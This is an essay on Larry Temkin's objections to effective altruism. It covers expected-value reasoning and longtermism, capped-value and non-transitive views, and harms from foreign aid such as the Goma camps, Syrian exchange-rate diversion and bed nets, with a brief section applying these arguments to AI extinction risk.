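In *Being Good in a World of Need*, Temkin uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. Poverty Elimination would certainly give 100 million people 75 good years each, at a welfare level of 100, in place of 15 miserable ones at −50. Multiplying welfare by years gives a gain of 825 billion units. Asteroid Deflector targets a danger that has a one-in-250,000 chance of wiping out humanity in the next 200 years. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, so it improves our chance of survival by four in a billion. Temkin supposes that survival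 would bring an expected 9 × 10^21 units, and four billionths of that is 36,000 billion. He then adds two backup machines, each insuring against the failure of the one before.

| Project | Chance it is needed, given the earlier projects | Expected value (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty Elimination | certain benefit | 825 |
| Asteroid Deflector | – | 36,000 |
| Backup Machine One | 1 in 20 | 1,800 |
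| Backup Machine Two | 1 in 2 | 900 |

Someone who maximizes expected value must pass over the poor three times in a row. Temkin would help the poor each time, and insists he understands the arithmetic. He writes that expected utility theory is "a tool, nothing more", and that we can know one project has more expected utility without knowing how much weight to give that fact.

Beckstead objected in correspondence that asteroid defence may be among the least effective ways to reduce existential risk, and that people in the movement expect returns thousands or millions of times better from work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy. MacAskill thinks that careful work on catastrophic risks does more good than the best malaria charities, even if we count only deaths in the next hundred years. Temkin grants that this matters if it is true. But he says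 that once donors have fully funded the better projects, the theory would still direct the next dollar to something like Asteroid Deflector. He is right about the theory, but this makes his example a warning about where the reasoning could lead rather than a criticism of what longtermists now fund.

He also asked Yeoh why longtermists care so much about humans. If only total happiness matters, it would be cheaper to engineer cockroaches that feel pleasure and send billions of them into space. Temkin suspects that people resist this because they think a great play has a kind of value that no number of lollipop licks could match. This is a good objection to anyone who counts only happiness and still puts humans first. But a consistent total utilitarian can accept sending the cockroaches, and a longtermist with a broader theory of value can agree with Temkin about the play.

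Temkin's remaining objection is that our extinction would make little difference to the overall good, because the universe is so large that it probably contains many other beings with excellent lives, and because such life will appear again if we die out. But if value simply adds up, the existence of other beings doesn't reduce the worth of our descendants' lives. The objection succeeds only if additional flourishing matters less when there is already plenty of it.

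### Capping each ideal

Temkin sketches a view of this kind in *Rethinking the Good*. On his capped model, each ideal, such as welfare, equality or freedom, can add only a limited amount to the goodness of an outcome. He compares it to the old gymnastics scoring rules, under which no routine could earn more than a ten. No amount of welfare could therefore make up for a complete absence of justice.

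A cap on the value of outcomes can reverse a longtermist comparison. In an example that is not Temkin's, one project will certainly save a million lives, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^15. If value is linear in lives saved, the gamble is worth 10^15 × 10^−6 = 10^9 lives, a thousand times as much as the certain rescue. If value is instead capped at that of 10^10 lives, and smaller rescues still count in full, the gamble is worth 10^10 × 10^−6 = 10,000 lives, a hundredth as much as the certain rescue. This reversal is compatible with all four axioms, because a person can cap the value of outcomes and still maximize expected value. The capped model may therefore be a more practical objection to longtermism than intransitivity is.

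But caps have implausible consequences. Huemer describes a huge population in which everyone has the same low level of welfare, and another of the same size in which almost everyone is better off and nobody is worse off. If both are close to the cap on welfare, the equal population counts as better because of its equality. He also objects that research on ancient Egypt could become relevant to whether to have a child, because the value of the child's life would depend on how many people have already lived well. A defender could let value approach the cap without reaching it, so that extra welfare always counts for something, but both problems would remain. Temkin's point about life on other planets has the same feature that Huemer finds absurd in the Egyptian case, so anyone who accepts Temkin's point has to explain what is wrong with Huemer's objection, and vice versa.

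Temkin offers the model tentatively and allows that a different one may work better. In 2009, Beckstead wrote an unpublished paper on its problems, and Temkin concedes that some of his cases are very counterintuitive.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Some of these drawbacks may be unavoidable. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory for evaluating uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that the ticket is good for one more happy year, and that the person can repeatedly swap it for one that offers ten times as many years with 99.9 percent of the previous chance of working. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 20,000 swaps, the prize is 10^20,000 years and the chance of getting it is about one in 490 million.

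If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than a guaranteed year of life. A theory that accepts this is called reckless. A timid theory permits refusing a swap at some point because of the slightly higher risk of getting nothing, no matter how many years the new ticket offers. The only other option is to deny transitivity, so that the last ticket can be worse than the first even though each ticket is better than the one before. This is a spectrum argument that varies probability instead of pain.

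Temkin's case against transitivity leads to the non-transitive option, and his capped model leads to the timid one. Timidity can be as hard to accept as recklessness. With the cap at 10^10 lives, saving 10^10 people for certain is better than a 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10^100. Tomi Francis, in a *Summary* of the paper, gives everyday examples of both. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a violent loan shark to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

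Defenders of the axioms cannot comfortably choose recklessness either. If value has no upper limit, we can describe a gamble with infinite expected value, such as a ½ chance of 2 units, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on forever. Judged by expected value, any chance of playing it, however small, is better than any finite prize, which violates continuity. The problem does not arise if gambles can have only finitely many outcomes, but then the axioms don't cover gambles with infinitely many.

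The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), responds to the paradox much as Temkin responds to the asteroid. When the theory gives bad results, he says, we can set it aside, as people have done for most of history. The dying person can just stop swapping, but they can't explain why the swap they refused was any worse than the one they had just accepted. A public body or a large foundation may have to explain such choices.

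### How much longtermism depends on the axioms

Longtermists have tried to show that their view rests on weaker assumptions than critics suppose. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that their conclusion does not depend on total utilitarianism, and that people who are averse to risk or give priority to the worse off can accept it too. They also say that one of the weakest points in their case is the charge that expected-value reasoning gives too much weight to tiny probabilities. Their argument that longtermism is compatible with different moral views answers Temkin's pluralism better than his doubts about transitivity, because someone who changes the considerations used to rank outcomes still assumes that outcomes can be ranked.

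*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) includes criticism of longtermism as well as support for it. Yeoh finds that the volume cites *Rethinking the Good* but does not work through its spectrum arguments. In a chapter on whether adding lives is neutral in value, Steele mentions the option of relaxing transitivity but does not take it. Other contributors reach conclusions close to Temkin's without needing "better than" to be intransitive. Curran denies that we can add up the complaints of separate future people to justify an otherwise impermissible choice. Unruh argues that beneficence is an imperfect duty, one that leaves us latitude, so nobody has to make the future go as well as possible.

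Yeoh thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Temkin's strong claim about intransitivity is correct, and recommends guaranteeing a minimum for present needs while also spending on unlikely disasters. That seems sensible, since a 20 percent chance should influence how the budget is spent without determining all of it.

### What this means for AI risk

Yeoh mentioned rogue AI when asking about longtermism, but Temkin did not address it in his reply. The dangers he had listed earlier in the conversation were nuclear war, biological and chemical weapons, asteroids and pandemics. Any application of his arguments to AI is therefore an inference, and it depends on which argument for worrying about AI is being considered.

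One case for reducing extinction risk multiplies a minute reduction in that risk by the vast number of people who might live in the future. Temkin's arguments apply to it in full, because it has the same structure as Asteroid Deflector. Another case rests on a high risk to people who are already alive. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and other researchers have publicly warned of an AI takeover, though a takeover might not kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now living. A programme that cut this to 9 percent would save 80 million of them in expectation.

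Temkin's arguments mostly don't apply to this second case. The harm is death, so the case doesn't involve adding up trivial burdens, and 8 billion lives fall below the cap of 10^10 used earlier. Cockroaches and distant civilizations are irrelevant. One could still dispute the 10 percent, or doubt that the programme would work, but those are empirical questions. Individual donors do still face tiny probabilities. If 100 million people shared the cost equally, each would reduce the risk by one in ten billion, which is worth 0.8 of a life in expectation. A donor who ignores chances that small would keep the money, and if all of them reasoned that way, the programme would never start.

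## Whether aid to poor countries does more harm than good

Most of Temkin's doubts about aid have nothing to do with the axioms. They concern what happens when money from rich countries reaches poor ones, and their target is an argument that he taught for decades. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin the walker's clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that the walker must save the child. Singer draws a general principle from this case and applies it to poverty:

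- If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do so.
- Deaths from hunger and preventable disease are very bad.
- By giving to aid organizations, people in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths without giving up anything morally significant.
- They therefore ought to give.

Temkin lived by this conclusion before he had read Singer. He recalls in the Templeton Foundation's *When Helping Does More Harm Than Good* that he met his wife in 1971 on a 31-mile sponsored walk against hunger. At Rice he collected donations in class, sometimes raising more than $10,000 in a year, and he and his wife matched every dollar. He later helped launch university chapters of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization, including one with Singer.

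Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2015, told Temkin several times that Singer and his followers were doing more harm than good. Temkin dismissed the idea until 3 April 2016, when Deaton repeated it over dinner at Temkin's home. Parfit and Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, answered almost word for word as Temkin always had. Temkin, who was only listening this time, was struck that three armchair philosophers were telling an economist he was wrong about an empirical question. He made that question the topic of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford in November 2017. His article *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019) grew out of the third lecture, and the book of the same name followed in 2022.

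### The altered ponds

Temkin lay awake after the dinner and thought up more than twenty variations on the pond example. In one, a tyrant guards the bridge to the drowning child and will let a rescuer cross only in exchange for a gun, which he will use to shoot five people. Temkin thinks it may be wrong to save the child on those terms. In other versions, the tyrant wants ammunition, or money that he will spend on weapons. In another, somebody has thrown the child into the pond and demands payment before allowing a rescue.

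Singer's rescue affects only the rescuer and the child, but in the tyrant case the tyrant also gains, and he uses the gain to harm other people. In the case of the thrown child, someone who gets paid for throwing in one child also has a reason to throw in another. None of this refutes effective altruism, since a donor who wants to do the most good would also refuse to trade five lives for one. But Singer's third premise does depend on who else gains from aid and what they do with their gains. Temkin says he can live with officials who merely pocket some of his money, but he worries about those who use it for evil ends.

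Marcos Picchio, in a review of *Being Good in a World of Need*, identifies a further worry in these cases, which is that donors may have a moral reason not to benefit wrongdoers even when the aid does more good than harm overall. Temkin treats this as a consideration to weigh, not an absolute prohibition.

### Capture by rulers and armed groups

Temkin told Then Do Better that Goma may be the worst ethical disaster in the history of international aid. In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered between 800,000 and a million people, most of them Tutsi. When a rebel army drove out the government, the government's leaders took hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them, many to camps around Goma in what was then Zaire. According to *Belief in Relief*, a review of a book by the journalist Linda Polman, about 250 aid organizations were soon spending more than $2 million a day, and the government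 in exile levied a "war tax" on relief supplies.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) worked in the camps and later published a history based on its archives and staff interviews. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet 2026) confirms the core of Temkin's account. Leaders responsible for the genocide controlled the camps, diverted aid on a massive scale, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and used the camps as bases for retaking Rwanda. In Tanzania, camp leaders drew up the lists of people entitled to food, and a comparison with MSF's vaccination lists showed that they had greatly exaggerated the numbers.

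MSF's national sections disagreed about whether to stay. The French section left at the end of 1994. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help, but the Belgians and the Dutch left a year later when nothing had improved. Goma is strong evidence that aid can strengthen mass murderers, but it is not evidence that all the aid was a mistake. MSF had come to Zaire to fight a cholera epidemic, and even the French section left only once the medical emergency was over.

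In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government took a share of aid through the exchange rate. Temkin says that at one point it took 51 cents of every aid dollar spent in the country, and that it pocketed hundreds of millions of dollars. The first figure matches the original study, *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, which puts the loss at nearly 51 cents per dollar in 2020. Aid agencies had to buy Syrian pounds at an official rate far worse than the market rate. In March 2021, a dollar bought 4,700 pounds on the market, but agencies got only 1,500. An agency that changed $100 received 150,000 pounds, worth about $32 at the market rate.

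Temkin's second figure goes beyond what the study documents. The study traces at least $113 million that UN agencies converted into Syrian pounds for purchases in 2020, at a loss of $60 million. The loss for 2019 and 2020 combined was about $100 million. The true total was probably higher, since the count leaves out salaries, cash assistance and spending by non-governmental organizations. But the 51 cents applies only to money spent inside Syria, and the documented loss for 2020 is about 2.4 percent of the roughly $2.5 billion that donor governments were giving each year. The study recommends that donors bargain together for a better rate, which the government had already granted to exporters for half of their earnings.

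### Staff, governments and hidden failures

Aid can also do harm even when nobody steals it. An aid group that pays more than the local hospital will attract some of its best doctors and nurses, and Temkin adds that a few may leave to work as drivers or clerks. Nobody counts the patients the hospital can no longer treat, although the aid group can count its own. Temkin does not estimate this loss, and he notes that workers who later emigrate may send money home. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) points out that foreign companies may also drain talent from other employers, and asks whether Temkin would have us buy only local goods.

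Deaton worries most about aid's effect on government. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he argues that poor countries develop when their governments respond to their citizens. Taxation encourages this, because people who pay for a government expect something in return. A government funded partly by aid needs less tax and has less reason to listen to its citizens. It can also leave health care and schooling to aid groups and then blame them for whatever goes wrong. Picchio calls this an "aid curse", by analogy with the resource curse that leaves many countries poor despite their natural wealth.

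Deaton points to the many countries that have received a great deal of aid and made little lasting progress. As MacAskill notes, this doesn't tell us much about cause, because donors also give more to countries that are doing badly, and there are only about 80 countries to compare. He also cites a 2014 policy paper by Jonathan Glennie and Andy Sumner, who find that most academic researchers now think aid generally helps growth, though they do not consider this proved. MacAskill says someone who distrusts such statistics could reasonably be agnostic. Deaton's mechanism is plausible, but neither the researchers' view nor agnosticism gives much reason to think that the harm outweighs the good aid does.

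Temkin also doubts Deaton's remedy. The countries in greatest need already have bad governments, so withholding aid would not spare them bad government. It would let people suffer now in the hope that their rulers become more responsive later. Temkin grants that an expected-value calculation could favour withholding aid, in which case effective altruists would have to side with Deaton, but he would still balk at it.

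Temkin also suspects that the public hears too little about aid's failures. In the abstracts published by the Uehiro Oxford Institute, he writes that aid organizations have every incentive to publicize their successes and to ignore or cover up the harm they do, and that independent evaluators may be unable to find it. He calls the scandal over Oxfam and prostitution the tip of the iceberg, but one scandal can't show that there are many more. MSF is a partial counterexample, since its French section publicly explained why it was leaving the Rwandan camps.

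### Whether the same harms come with bed nets

The obvious response is to accept these warnings and choose better charities. In *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?*, Wood (2023) reduces Temkin's dilemma to the question of whether aid from non-governmental organizations is any good. MacAskill thinks even this question is too broad, because donors need to know about the best charities they can find, not typical ones. Most critics of aid have studied money that governments give to other governments to promote growth, whereas effective altruists concerned with poverty mostly support private health charities.

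Health programmes have a much better record. MacAskill writes that eradicating smallpox has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980, and that international aid paid a third of the cost. Deaton himself makes an exception for health, and Picchio quotes him as writing that "external aid has saved millions of lives."

MacAskill's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. Many studies, including randomized trials, have found that such nets reduce illness and death at very low cost. The foundation's partners carry out surveys every six months for two and a half years after each distribution, and more than 80 percent of the nets are still hanging after the first six months.

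Armed men also have less use for a bed net than for food or cash, so Goma and Syria are weak evidence about the effects of nets. But the other worries remain. MacAskill concedes that the foundation partly displaces other funders, that its nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance, and that it may draw skilled workers away from other jobs. GiveWell has looked into each of these problems. Deaton suggests that a private charity that runs a clinic may free the government to spend its own money on something else. Temkin suggests that most development economists would see only a difference of degree between private and official aid. Picchio complains that Temkin cites no literature for this and relies on his own survey of the field.

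Trials of bed nets can't show whether private health aid weakens governments. They compare people with and without nets who live under the same government, so any damage to the government would affect both groups and the comparison wouldn't detect it. Picchio thinks Temkin should have asked when Deaton is right instead of what follows if he is, and that is a better question. The benefit of bed nets is large and well documented, while the damage they might do to government is a conjecture, so the case for funding them still holds. The case for sending large sums through a hostile government's banks is much weaker.

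### Harm that no single donor causes

In reply to the advice to choose better charities, Temkin argues that even if every donor picked a charity that does more good than harm, all the donors together could still do more harm than good. He calls this an Each-We Dilemma, following Parfit. In his example, Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir that supplies a million people. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in at once, her watch battery will pollute the water very slightly.

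Suppose the pollution makes each person ill for one hour. Most people would say Uhuru should dive in. But if 30,000 rescuers do the same, each of the million people is ill for 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Temkin thinks an outcome like that could be worse than brain damage to 30,000 children. A donation might likewise save a life while making a government very slightly less responsive to each of its citizens.

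This argument, unlike the others, depends on giving up transitivity. If every rescue makes the outcome better no matter how many came before, then by transitivity 30,000 rescues are better than none, which Temkin denies. Anyone who keeps transitivity has to say that at some point one more rescue makes things worse, and a well-informed effective altruist would stop there.

MacAskill objects that the dilemma depends on two assumptions. One is that the total harm from a single donation exceeds the total benefit. He thinks this is false of the charities GiveWell recommends. The other is that many small harms can never outweigh a few large ones. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, argue that Temkin's case is more controversial than it looks, partly because of what it implies about impartiality. MacAskill agrees with them that the second assumption is incompatible with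 treating people's identities as morally irrelevant.

He accepts that harms might instead grow faster than benefits as donations increase, but he knows of no evidence that they do. Even if they did, donors who considered what everyone else was giving could tell when another donation would do harm, and could then give elsewhere.

### What Temkin thinks the rich should do

Temkin concludes that well-off people are open to serious moral criticism if they ignore the needy, but that what they should do instead is much less clear than most people have realized. He does not conclude that aid does more harm than good. In a review of *Being Good in a World of Need*, O'Brien (2025) contrasts his view with that of the many effective altruists who think it is relatively clear what we are obligated to do.

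Temkin's own giving has changed less than his arguments might suggest. He told the Templeton Foundation that he still gives to Oxfam, Doctors Without Borders and three of GiveWell's four top-rated charities. He now gives more to work on human rights and justice, and focuses more on poor people in richer countries, where governments are more responsive but a dollar usually buys much less. He thinks donors as a group should divide their money between relief, development and long-term political change. *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, a sympathetic reply to his article, likewise urges effective altruists to think harder about reforming global institutions.

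In the 2019 article, Temkin admits that he has offered no empirical evidence for his worries and leaves that work to social scientists. MacAskill replies that almost any action might do harm, so we can't decide what to do from a list of possible harms without some idea of how likely and how large they are. This is a fair criticism of the article. He adds that Singer's argument is about spending on luxuries. Even if every development programme failed, the money could still do good elsewhere, and he estimates that $10,000 could spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages. Temkin would agree that doubts about aid don't justify spending the money on oneself.

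### Being good and doing the most good

Temkin has another objection, which would apply even if every charity worked perfectly. Suppose you see a child drowning while you are wearing a $5,000 watch that you can't take off in time. If you jump in, you will ruin the watch. If you call for help and walk away, you can sell it and give the money to a charity that will save two children. Temkin thinks there would be something deeply wrong with you if you could do that. In his view, coming face to face with someone in danger creates a special duty to help them, and a virtuous person would feel that duty. He says something similar about searching the rubble for survivors days after an earthquake, which is almost never a cost-effective way to save lives.

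A strict utilitarian could reply that two lives count for more than one, and that our horror at the person who walks away only reflects a useful habit of rescuing people. Many effective altruists don't need this reply, because they already accept that morality involves more than doing the most good. The watch example may be a bigger problem for Singer. If part of what we owe the drowning child comes from meeting the child face to face, his pond example can't show that we owe as much to a child we will never meet. Temkin still holds that our general duty to help does not weaken with distance, but he needs other arguments to support this.

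Fairness can also conflict with saving as many lives as possible. Suppose a vaccination programme can protect 1,000 children in villages near a road or, for the same money, 700 in remote villages. If it always maximises the number of children protected per dollar, it will choose the villages near the road every year, and the remote children will never be vaccinated. Temkin holds that fairness and justice give us reasons to help that are missing from measures of health gained per dollar. But vaccinating the remote children instead leaves 300 more children unprotected that year, and he has no formula for deciding when fairness justifies that.

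Yeoh raised a real case of this kind with Temkin. Britain's National Health Service generally won't pay more than about £30,000 for an extra year of good-quality life, but it makes exceptions for premature babies and people with rare genetic diseases. Temkin answered that fairness differs from efficiency. He also asked why we should weigh one patient's expensive treatment against other patients' cheaper ones when society spends billions on stadiums and private jets. That is a good question for a society, but a charity with a fixed budget still has to choose between the villages.
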